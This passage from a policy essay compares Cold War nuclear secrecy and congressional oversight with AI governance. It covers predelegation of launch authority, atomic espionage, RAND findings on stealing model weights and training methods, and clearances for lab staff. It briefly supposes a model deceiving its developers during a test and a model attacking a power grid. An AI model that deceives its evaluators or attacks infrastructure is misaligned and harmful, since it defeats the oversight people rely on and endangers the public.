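| Settling differences between the chambers | Its own members formed the negotiating team | House and Senate negotiators |
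| Secret papers | Could classify its own from 1954 | Depend largely on markings made by the agencies |

For example, a 1951 rule required the Atomic Energy Commission to notify the committee before sharing secret nuclear data with another country. The proposal had to stay before the committee for 30 days while Congress was in session, and Congress could block it during that time. Lawmakers later extended the procedure to other decisions, including some about what information to keep secret. Officials knew the committee could obstruct them, so they consulted it before deciding, and it often got its way without a formal vote.

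The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had about 20 staff at a time when the law held most committees to ten. Its senators also questioned the president's nominees. In 1958 they confirmed John McCone to lead the Atomic Energy Commission only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run it. His predecessor, Lewis Strauss, had withheld information from the committee, arguing that he was also the president's confidential adviser. This worked for a while, but Senator Clinton Anderson and others became so hostile that Strauss declined a second term.

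The Joint Committee was fairly passive until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. That autumn, a panel of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash program to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The Joint Committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to go ahead, and in January 1950 he did. The public learned of the debate mainly because a Joint Committee member, Senator Edwin Johnson, let it slip on television. The scientists' report stayed secret until the 1970s.

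Eighteen legislators could take part in one of the biggest decisions of the Cold War, but citizens couldn't read the case against it. Letting more people in on the secret did not guarantee that they would disagree with each other.

The committee did some of its best work by inspecting sites in person. In late 1960 several members toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, in some places guarded by a single American sentry. They warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that this was dangerous, and in 1962 he ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe. Like Senator Dick Clark's trip to Africa before the vote on Angola, the tour gave legislators facts that the agencies hadn't offered.

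### Why critics thought the committee captured

The Joint Committee guarded its secrets and told the rest of Congress very little. Stuart Symington had spent 18 years on the Senate Armed Services Committee without finding out how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. When he asked on behalf of a Foreign Relations subcommittee where the overseas weapons were, the military refused to tell him. He joined the Joint Committee in 1971 to get the answer. According to a 1974 White House file, now at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, many members of Congress felt inadequately informed about atomic matters, and the Joint Committee was backing a bill that would require it to report to Congress every year.

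When Symington joined the committee, he was shocked by how closely its staff seemed allied with the part of the Navy that wanted more nuclear submarines, and disturbed by the influence of that group's leader, Admiral Hyman Rickover. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member, had complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the agency.

Almost all of the committee's members also wanted more nuclear weapons and more nuclear power, and overseers who want a program to grow mostly ask why it isn't growing faster. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who published the main study of the committee in 1961, thought the country would almost certainly have spent substantially less on atomic energy if ordinary committees had been in charge. They counted the program's technical progress as an achievement, though a taxpayer might object to the extra spending.

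Concerns about civilian reactors led to the end of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. People who lived near proposed power plants wanted to know whether the plants were safe, and the Atomic Energy Commission was both promoting the plants and regulating them. In 1974 Congress split the commission into two agencies and began giving nuclear questions to other committees. Two years later the advocacy group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The House took away its power over legislation in January 1977, and the law that abolished it received final approval that September (U.S. Congress, 1977). The U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* now requires officials to keep the committees with jurisdiction fully informed, as they once had to keep the Joint Committee.

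The committee is good evidence that secrecy need not leave decisions to the executive. It is weaker evidence that secret oversight works in general, because its power came partly from a lack of resistance. One scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service attributed its success to the "inability or the unwillingness" of the executive to assert a counterclaim. The committee mostly pushed presidents to build more, so nobody knows how it would have fared if it had spent 30 years telling them to stop.

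### How the decision to use the bomb became the president's

In July 1945 Truman approved a directive ordering the air force to attack one of four Japanese cities as soon after August 3 as the weather allowed. Commanders chose the day and the target, and did not need a new order for the second bomb. On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic attacks be made without his express authority.

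Alex Wellerstein, who wrote about Truman's fight for control of the bomb in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, has argued that presidential control began as a restraint on the military. Later events fit this argument. Congress gave custody of the bombs to civilians in 1946, though the military gradually got most of them back. A secret 1948 policy paper left decisions about their use to the president. In November 1950, after Truman had spoken carelessly about using the bomb in Korea, the White House told the press that only the president could authorize its use.

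Congress never passed a law giving the president authority to order the use of nuclear weapons or taking it away. That authority rests on his constitutional role as commander in chief and on the executive branch's own rules. The *Basic National Security Policy* that Eisenhower approved in 1956, reproduced in The President and the Bomb, reserved the decision to him and said he would also decide on any authorization given "in advance".

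The present procedure is public in outline:

1. A military aide stays near the president with a satchel of attack options, often called the "football". The president carries a card of identification codes.
2. The president speaks to the Pentagon's command center. Advisers such as the secretary of defense may join the call, but none of them has to agree.
3. An officer challenges the president with a code, and he answers from the card. This confirms who he is. It doesn't test whether the order is wise.
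4. The command center sends a short coded message to the launch crews.
5. The crews check it against codes in their safes and fire.

Below the president, at least two people have to act together at each stage. At the top there is one person.

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a missile officer in training, asked how he could be sure that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force told him he had no need to know and discharged him. His question is an obvious challenge to Aschenbrenner's argument that generals can refuse illegal orders.

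### The authority Eisenhower gave away in advance

Eisenhower secretly gave some of his generals and admirals permission to order a nuclear attack themselves, while the public thought only the president could.

President Eisenhower was worried that a Soviet attack might kill him or cut off his communications. In the mid-1950s he began by approving the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States. A February 1957 draft, summarized in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed and required them to report to the president immediately afterwards. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, he soon came to support broader instructions covering other kinds of attack. The archive has documented a December 1958 meeting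 in which he discussed the subject with his advisers. He approved detailed instructions in late 1959.

The main case they had in mind was a nuclear attack on the United States that left senior defense officials unable to reach the president. Under the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the commander had to respect agreements with allies if he fired from their territory, and had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them. Parts of the text are still blacked out, including the words stating what he could use the weapons for.

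Advance permission can spread further than the person who grants it intends. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the Pentagon around 1960, reported that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, had passed similar authority down to his subordinates. Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of most days, and his ships lost contact with Hawaii.

Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson apparently kept Eisenhower's arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. It nearly came to light during the 1964 election, when Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, claimed that NATO's commander already had some authority to use nuclear weapons. Johnson told an audience in Seattle that they could be released only by presidential decision. Johnson could check which claim was true, but voters could not.

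The National Security Archive requested the predelegation papers in 1993. Five years later it received a heavily censored set, which it published with *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). According to Burr (2001), the full instructions came out only on appeal, when the panel of officials that hears classification disputes declassified them on April 4, 2001, more than 40 years after Eisenhower signed them. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of predelegation still existed, and the White House wouldn't comment.

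The declassified papers don't make clear whether any president told the Joint Committee about the instructions. Since 1954 the committee had had a legal right to information from the Pentagon about the military's uses of atomic energy, so members could have demanded the instructions if they had known about them.

Eisenhower's advance authorization for commanders to use nuclear weapons was close to what Pozen calls a deep secret. The usual justification for secrecy, that disclosure would help an enemy, fits it badly. If Soviet leaders had known that killing Eisenhower wouldn't prevent retaliation, they would have had less reason to try. Officials could have announced the general policy while keeping the codes and the exact conditions secret. The announcement might have alarmed allies, as well as Americans who disliked the idea of an admiral starting a nuclear war. But those were political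 risks, and voters were entitled to hold officials accountable for the policy.

### What Congress asked in 1976 and 2017

In March 1976 a House subcommittee chaired by Clement Zablocki held hearings on who should control the first use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists had argued the year before that no one person should make that decision, and proposed that the president get the consent of a group of congressional leaders. At the hearings, Gerald Miller, a retired admiral who had helped plan nuclear strikes, said that the head of North American air defense had been delegated authority to use nuclear weapons under tight restrictions. The documents proving that Eisenhower had gone much further in delegating this authority were still secret.

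Congress didn't change the system, and the foreign affairs committees didn't return to it for 41 years. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee took it up again in November 2017, several Democrats said they were worried about President Trump's temperament. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, told the committee that officers could refuse an illegal order. Senators asked what would happen then, and he said he didn't know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, pointed out that a president could replace a defense secretary or a commander who refused.

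The third witness, the political scientist Peter Feaver, distinguished between the military waking the president to tell him that an attack is coming and the president waking the military because he wants to start one. The first case leaves almost no time, but the second needn't be rushed, and many more people would have a chance to object.

The main bills since then deal with first use of nuclear weapons. In 2016, Representative Ted Lieu, who later wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, and Senator Edward Markey first introduced a bill that would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Adam Smith and Elizabeth Warren have proposed a simpler bill, which states that the United States will not use nuclear weapons first. Opponents say that allies such as South Korea rely on the threat of first use, and that Congress can't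 take command of the armed forces away from the president. Neither bill has passed either chamber.

The president's authority over nuclear weapons is well known, and members of Congress could have voted on it at any time in the last 70 years without classified information.

### Secrecy and the clock

People usually defend the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike by pointing to how little time he would have. A missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in about 30 minutes. In that time, satellites have to detect it, officers have to decide whether the warning is real, and somebody has to reach the president. To launch the missiles in American silos before they are destroyed, he also has to leave several minutes for the order to reach the crews. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

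| Situation | Rough time available | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missile from a submarine near the coast | 15 minutes' flight or less | The attacker |
| Missile from Russia | 30 minutes' flight, leaving the president perhaps six to ten | The attacker |
| President considering a first strike | Usually hours, days or longer | Mostly the president |
| Anthropic's deadline for the June 2026 directive | 90 minutes | The Commerce Department |
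| Government access to a new model before outside partners get it | Up to 30 days | Executive Order 14409 |
| Super Intelligence Force's report | 120 days | The president |

The need to respond quickly to a missile attack explains less of the president's control over nuclear weapons than it seems to. The secret policy paper gave the president the decision to use them in 1948, when the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb and neither country had long-range missiles. Missiles later became a reason to keep the rule. Even now, a president doesn't have to fire back within minutes, because submarines at sea would survive the attack. He has to hurry only if he wants to launch the missiles in silos before they are destroyed.

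Time pressure explains Eisenhower's advance permissions to use nuclear weapons better than secrecy does. Because warning of an attack would be short, he passed the decision to commanders who might be out of contact. Secrecy kept the public from finding out and prevented anyone outside the executive branch from debating the permissions.

### Where AI differs

Most decisions about AI aren't made during an attack, and training a frontier model takes months. The department chose to give Anthropic 90 minutes in June 2026, and the published accounts don't explain why officials couldn't have told a congressional committee the same day. Officials who say they have no time to consult should have to show what would happen if they waited.

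There will be exceptions, such as a model attacking a power grid, when somebody might have to cut off its servers within minutes. Governments will be tempted to give permission in advance, as Eisenhower did for nuclear weapons. If they do, they could publish who holds the authority and roughly when it applies, and keep the technical triggers secret.

Ownership is a larger difference. Under the 1946 Act the government owned the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it, so the Joint Committee could control atomic energy by controlling one agency. Private companies own the leading AI models, so a similar committee would have to deal with several developers and their investors, and with officials at Commerce, the NSA and the White House. It couldn't hoard information the way the old committee did, which would make it less powerful but might leave the rest of Congress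 better informed.

AI also had a large civilian market from the start. Nuclear power took about two decades to attract enough interest from other committees, local residents and campaigners to end the Joint Committee's control over policy. Schools, banks and hospitals already use AI, and nearly every committee in Congress can claim some authority over it. This makes it harder for a small group of enthusiasts to run policy in private, unless officials move the most capable models into a classified project, as Aschenbrenner's plan would. Such a project would resemble the atomic program of 1950 much more than today's AI industry does.

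Supporters of Deeks's Joint Committee on AI can copy only some features of the old atomic energy committee. A duty on agencies to keep the new committee informed would be much stronger in a statute than in the chambers' own rules. One analyst of the old committee thought the Atomic Energy Commission might have ignored the duty if it had come from a resolution. Congress would have to do without the legislative veto, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down vetoes that bypass the president. Congress can still require an agency to report a decision and then wait before carrying it out. Even a few days' wait would have let a committee question the list of partners chosen to get Mythos 5 back early before their access was restored.

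## Does secrecy protect a technical lead, and what does it cost safety work?

Soviet spies were sending the Manhattan Project's secrets to Moscow while the army was keeping them from Congressman Engel. This poses a difficulty for Aschenbrenner's plan, which needs secrecy to preserve a lead and also needs safety researchers who can still work under that secrecy.

### What the atomic spies were worth

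According to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, an informant in the British civil service tipped off the Soviets within days of Britain's secret 1941 decision to begin research on an atomic bomb. Soviet spies then found out about the Manhattan Project before the FBI did.

The most useful reports came from two physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, arrived with the British team in 1944. He described the "implosion" method, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until a chain reaction can run, and handed over a sketch of the plutonium bomb showing its components and main dimensions. Theodore Hall, who had joined the laboratory at 18, described the same bomb. Neither knew the other was spying, so Soviet officials could check one account against the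 other.

Fuchs confessed in 1950 and went to prison. American codebreakers identified Hall from decoded Soviet cables, but the government never charged him, partly because a trial would have revealed that the United States could read the cables. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that another Los Alamos spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer, stayed hidden for 70 years. Other spies may also have gone undetected.

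The historian David Holloway thinks espionage cut "months or even years" from the Soviet bomb program, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). A newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. These are informed guesses. The program was also short of uranium, which stolen designs could not supply. Soviet teams found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in occupied Germany, and the program's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, reportedly thought that this alone saved a year. In 1951 his scientists tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter than their copy of the American bomb and about twice as powerful, so they could probably have built a bomb eventually without Fuchs.

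The American nuclear lead lasted just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. Perfect secrecy might have extended it to five or six. That extra year or two would matter by Aschenbrenner's standards, since he thinks superintelligence would need a margin of that size. But the Manhattan Project had guarded sites, vetted staff and strict compartments, much like the project he proposes, and its most important design still leaked before the first test.

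### What the government chose to publish

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's official history of the bomb project. The Smyth Report described the secret sites and the basic physics of fission and chain reactions. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Alex Wellerstein said he could think of no other case in which a country used a superweapon and then immediately published a book on how it was made.

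The book also gave the thousands of scientists about to return to their universities a rough guide to what they could discuss. General Groves wrote in the preface, which von Hippel quotes in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, that it contained all the scientific information the government could release without harming national security. Anyone who revealed more risked prosecution. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, describes a delicate game between openness and secrecy. Smyth recalled that the book's intended title, "Atomic Bombs", was dropped for secrecy, leaving it with a cumbersome subtitle.

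Groves insisted that the Smyth Report gave away nothing important, while some scientists thought it gave away nearly everything. It left out implosion. An early printing mentioned that a by-product of fission could stop a reactor, and the editors cut the sentence from the next edition. The Soviet translation kept it, which suggests that someone in Moscow had compared the two versions and noticed the deletion.

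By then the most valuable secret, that an atomic bomb would work at all, had ended over Hiroshima.

### Eleven lines about the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the U.S. government went to court to enforce the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had used interviews and published material to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print his article, which the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* lists as "The H-Bomb Secret: To Know How Is to Ask Why".

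In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the trial judge, Warren (1979), recounts that he temporarily barred publication on March 9 at the government's request. He issued a longer injunction later that month. As quoted in the encyclopedia entry *U.S. v. The Progressive*, he reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but he feared that a mistaken ruling against the government could end in nuclear war. As far as he knew, no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way.

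Scientists who knew the field disputed that there was much to protect. In a statement reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, they said the basic "secret" was in eleven lines of the manuscript. They wrote that an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could work it out from public documents. The magazine then asked the judge to lift the injunction because the secret was already out. He refused, but his published ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), names the three key concepts.

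In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by an amateur researcher that contained similar information. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive ran the article unchanged. The magazine's editors claimed that the attempt to suppress the article had disclosed far more technical information than the article itself did. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. A foreign physicist would not have known from Morland's article alone whether he was right, and the lawsuit strongly suggested that he was.

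### Secrecy as a form of regulation

A Defense Science Board task force advising the Pentagon (1970) guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised officials not to rely on more than one year for anything vital. Both figures were based on the members' experience and judgment rather than on a count of cases. The members included Edward Teller, a principal designer of the hydrogen bomb and a supporter of military research.

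The task force thought secrecy worked better against "restrained friends" and incompetents than against a determined adversary. It also thought openness had helped the United States. The American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and work on civilian reactors sped up after declassification in the mid-1950s. Other things also changed in those years, so these cases are only suggestive. The task force wanted to keep research mostly open but protect detailed designs and manufacturing techniques. It thought the volume of classified technical information could fall by as much as 90 percent.

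Congress returned to the subject in the 1990s with a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) treats secrecy as a form of government regulation, except that the public can't know how much of it there is or what it requires. Secrecy grows because the people harmed by a secret often don't know it exists, so they can't lobby against it the way a company lobbies against a safety rule it finds too expensive.

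The commission estimated that officials took 3.6 million new classification actions in 1995, almost 400,000 of them at the Top Secret level. More than 1.5 billion pages over 25 years old were still classified. Pozen's figure for new classification actions in 2008 was more than six times as high as the 1995 estimate, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable. The commission believed that classifying so much made the important secrets less safe, because people stop respecting a marking they see on everything. It proposed a statute requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything. Officials could not use the statute to withhold information from Congress.

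A witness who had advised the commission told Congress twenty years later that most of its recommendations had never been carried out, according to testimony posted by Unredacted. The National Declassification Center, which Obama created in 2009, is a partial exception. Congress never passed the statute the commission proposed, so AI secrets now enter much the same system that the commission criticized.

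### Five kinds of AI secret

A state that wanted to protect a lead in AI would have several things to hide, and they differ in how easily they escape.

| Kind of secret | Can its owner keep it from a capable state? | For how long? | What outside safety researchers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Probably not yet, if the model is online | Until theft, or until newer models make them obsolete | Direct study of the model's inner workings |
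| Training methods | With more difficulty than weights | Weeks to years | The chance to trace a fault back to the method that caused it |
| Evaluation results | Perhaps, while the model is unreleased | Usually until release | The chance to check or repeat the test |
| Incidents | Often, if no outsider is harmed | Possibly years | Warning of a fault their own models may share |
| Existence of a project | Not if it is large | Perhaps years from the public, far less from spies | Any chance to object |

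Only the first two rows draw on systematic studies, which collected expert opinion. The other rows are inferences from history and from how AI companies work.

The usual starting point is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to armed break-ins, and described five levels of security. The most capable attackers might have 1,000 specialists, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged that defending an internet-connected model against them was "currently not feasible" and might take five years. It knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model had leaked irreversibly.

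The size of model weights gives them one natural defense against theft. Frontier models take up terabytes, so RAND suggested physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. If a data center let out only one megabyte a second, it could still send text answers to several thousand users at once, but a thief would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte file, which would give defenders time to notice.

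The FAR.AI talk *Security* estimates that by 2026 most frontier labs had nearly finished level 2 and were moving toward level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. This is one speaker's estimate, and the labs don't publish their own. The newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration* says that most known Chinese frontier models have open weights, so American spies would have little reason to steal them, and a Chinese lab that wants to catch up can already build on them legally.

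*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's main new study since 2024, draws on consultations with 20 experts and identifies 44 ways to steal the methods used to train AI models. Many of the most valuable methods are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Engineers need to know them to do their work, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs.

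Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, close to the rate Aschenbrenner assumed. A secret method that halves it again therefore equals about eight months of average progress.

Rivals may find a secret method themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its training method and full reasoning hidden. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list reasoning models among the ideas that outsiders can easily notice. As with the atomic bomb, a working example showed competitors that the approach was worth trying.

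Protecting methods against the most capable states would require living and working conditions that few AI researchers have agreed to. The 2026 study's top security level includes on-site living quarters, travel restrictions, no remote work, and a rule that no one may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. Intelligence specialists mostly considered the stricter physical measures essential, while some specialists from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. The study concludes that companies might need government help at the top two levels, which supports Aschenbrenner, but it doesn't show that the government would succeed.

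A test result about an unreleased model can stay secret for months. After release, anyone with access can run their own tests, and secrecy protects much less unless the result depends on hidden test material, such as unfixed software flaws. So when CAISI stopped publishing evaluations in 2026, rivals could still learn most of the same things about public models by testing them. The change mainly hurt people without the money or skill to test a model properly, including most legislators.

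The victim of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face can disclose it. But if a model deceives its own developers during a test, only the company's staff know, and a company or agency could hide the incident for years. Hiding it does very little to protect a technical lead, because a competitor who learns that a training run produced a deceptive model learns mostly what to avoid.

Secrecy can itself alert a rival to a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. The American public didn't learn about the bomb until August 1945. If the leading AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, that would be a similar clue, in addition to the physical signs that Katzke and Futerman expect would reveal a project.

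### What safety researchers lose

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can review safety work. A small group of physicists working in secret correctly ruled out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Another small group working in secret designed the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. They expected an explosion of about six megatons and got fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Few outside physicists had the chance to catch the error, and nobody can say whether one would have.

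Compartments can also keep people from learning about dangers in their own work. Richard Feynman recalled that workers handling uranium at Oak Ridge didn't know that water makes a much smaller quantity dangerous, because the army had kept the physics from them. After a colleague from Los Alamos happened to see how they were storing it, Feynman was sent to explain, and the plant changed its procedures. This is one man's recollection, told as a funny story decades later, but the mechanism would carry over to AI. A safety researcher trying to explain a model's odd behavior may need to see its training data, training method and test results. Under RAND's strictest rules, these might be in separate compartments, with no one person allowed into all of them.

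Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating safety work. In 2015 a large team repeated 100 published psychology experiments and found a statistically significant effect in 36 percent of them, compared with 97 percent of the originals. The team could check these findings only because the original studies were public. AI safety results might hold up much better or worse, but if a secret evaluation wrongly clears a model, the error may survive until the model does something the evaluators had concluded it couldn't do.

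Labs that don't learn about each other's incidents also have to discover the same faults separately. In 1975 a reactor in Leningrad of the type later used at Chernobyl suffered a partial meltdown. Soviet officials kept the details from operators at other plants, including those at Chernobyl, who most needed them. As a result, the operators knew too little about how the design could surge out of control. Secrecy was only part of the cause of the 1986 disaster, since the designers knew about serious faults and were slow to fix them.

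Aviation has a better way to share safety information than AI does. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. A similar system for AI could describe a fault and the conditions that produced it without revealing the company's training method, although a rival might sometimes guess whose model it was.

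No one has measured how much secrecy harms AI safety work. The faults that outsiders would have found in secret models have not been counted, and they are hard to count while the models stay secret. How well secrecy protects a technical lead is just as poorly measured.

### Findings that should reach fewer people

Some safety research, like the NSA's hacking tests, would be dangerous to publish in full. A report showing that a model can design a pathogen might include the design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that techniques applied after training are often cheap, so a small team could use one to make a publicly available model much more capable. Even the Defense Science Board, which wanted to declassify most technical information, made an exception for serious weaknesses in systems already in use. It added that the secrecy must not stop people from recognizing the problem or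 fixing it.

Computer security has a workable custom for disclosing flaws. A researcher who finds one tells the company that can fix it and publishes later, often after 90 days. Without that deadline, the company may not fix the flaw. An AI lab that finds a dangerous weakness could similarly warn other developers and a government testing center first. It could publish the general finding at once, so that other researchers know what to look for, and hold back the details that would help an attacker.

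A case from biology shows how hard it can be to decide which research details to withhold. In late 2011 an American advisory board recommended that two research teams remove key details from papers on how the H5N1 flu virus could spread between mammals. After seeing revised versions, the board reversed its recommendation, unanimously for one paper and by a divided vote for the other, and both appeared in full in 2012. Experts who had read the papers still disagreed about what a reader could do with them.

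The 90-day custom also assumes that someone can fix the flaw. If a researcher discovers a cheap way to strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are already public, no company can recall the copies, and the flaw would remain after the waiting period. Long secrecy is easiest to defend for such a finding, until someone else discovers it.

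## What security clearances would change for AI lab staff

A lab that keeps a dangerous finding secret has to choose which employees may know about it. If the finding is classified, government officials make that choice by granting or refusing security clearances.

Aschenbrenner would require clearances for the researchers on his proposed project. The companies have asked for less. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the White House to speed up clearances for industry staff and to open classified channels between the labs and the intelligence agencies. Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the labs should be treated as strategic national assets, though he has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, the campaign group Humans First has warned about foreign nationals working at AI companies.

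In September 2025, ClearanceJobs described the AI provisions of an intelligence authorization bill as a sign that "AI security and clearance policy are converging". The site advertises jobs to people with clearances, so it has a commercial interest in that convergence.

### Clearances at the labs now

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told security agencies to build partnerships with "willing" AI companies, which may include "assisting with personnel vetting". The public text doesn't mention clearances, and outsiders can't tell whether the classified annex he also ordered mentions them.

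*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) doesn't mention clearances. In it, Trump told agencies to share their classified assessments of models with developers "as appropriate". To do that, officials can either brief someone at the company who holds a clearance or write a version that anyone there may read.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear weapons stockpile, drew up a list of warning signs that Anthropic's technical staff were allowed to see. The staff used it to build a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions, without needing the weapons data behind the list.

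Some labs also run models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment that "keeps cleared OpenAI personnel in the loop". Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that xAI had already agreed to put Grok on the Pentagon's classified systems, and that Anthropic rejected terms the other two accepted. Anthropic had released a version of Claude for classified work in 2025. The companies don't seem to publish how many staff hold clearances.

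AI labs have also recruited people who spent their careers in national security. According to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, OpenAI's board includes a former NSA director, Paul Nakasone, and Anthropic's national security council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. People in these roles may be able to receive a secret warning, but they aren't the ones who would fix the model.

### Getting a clearance and losing it

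An AI researcher can't simply apply for a clearance. The usual route for a contractor's employee has five stages:

1. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors the company, normally because it needs secrets to do a contract. The senior manager in charge has to pass the checks too, and the company must show that foreign investors can't influence the classified work.
2. The employee fills in a long questionnaire. Investigators check finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and criminal record, and may interview neighbors and friends. Some agencies, including the CIA, add a polygraph.
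3. An adjudicator weighs the results against 13 guidelines, which cover such things as foreign influence, debt and past handling of protected information. Doubts count against the applicant.
4. Once the employee has access, automated checks keep looking for arrests, money trouble and other warning signs. The employee must also report certain foreign trips and contacts.
5. If something turns up, the agency can suspend access immediately. It normally has to give written reasons before revoking the clearance, and a contractor's employee can usually ask for a hearing.

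The second and third stages are slow. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, the Government Accountability Office found that the fastest 90 percent of initial Top Secret clearances took 206 days on average as of early 2025, against a goal of 114. At that pace, a lab that started the process on the day Trump signed the June order would have waited until late December.

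Officials can grant interim access to classified information while they investigate an applicant. In January 2025 Trump authorized it for new White House staff for up to six months. One aide reportedly worked there for more than a year before submitting the background-check forms. A president can therefore let people he trusts work without a completed investigation for as long as he chooses.

Trump's June memorandum also calls for a reserve of AI experts outside government who could help in a crisis. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) warns that even fast-track federal hiring routinely takes three to six months, and that clearances would add further delay. The reserve would be of little use in an emergency unless its members already had clearances.

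### The people a clearance would leave out

Normally only American citizens can hold a clearance. A 1995 executive order makes a narrow exception for foreigners with special expertise, who may see nothing more sensitive than the United States would release to their own government. Under that limit, a Chinese researcher would probably get no access.

A citizenship requirement for clearances would have kept Enrico Fermi off the Manhattan Project in December 1942, when he ran the first nuclear reactor, because he didn't become a US citizen until 1944. Klaus Fuchs, who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, joined the project after Britain said it had vetted him.

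Nobody outside the companies knows how many people an AI lab would lose if its staff needed security clearances. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that in July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who couldn't get a clearance must be smaller, because the figure includes immigrants who have become citizens. The article also reports that 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China, but that figure covers researchers worldwide. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes Chinese nationals as "a large fraction" of frontier researchers in American labs.

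Many of these researchers could work elsewhere. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States has been good at keeping the top Chinese AI researchers already there, but limited data suggest that more of the younger ones are staying in China. A rule that barred Chinese researchers from the most interesting work would probably lead more of them to stay in China.

The government has already come close to such a rule. The June directive to Anthropic treated letting a foreign employee use the models as an export, so the company had to cut off its foreign staff along with its customers. According to The Information, officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether, but left the idea out of the directive because industry objected.

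Just Security recommends a middle course that defense contractors and chipmakers have used for decades. A company writes a plan for who may access which technology and vets each person according to the harm they could do. Most lab employees would need only a check of their legal status and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models would also answer questions about foreign contacts, and the few who could copy the weights would undergo something like a clearance investigation.

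This would let far more foreign staff keep working, though Chinese nationals would probably still be kept out of tests meant to draw out weapons information, which are the safety tests that most need careful review.

California law can require employers to give employees, on request, a copy of an outside investigator's report about them. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation. An employee could then lose access to her work without ever seeing the reasons, whereas a clearance holder would normally get written reasons and a chance to answer them.

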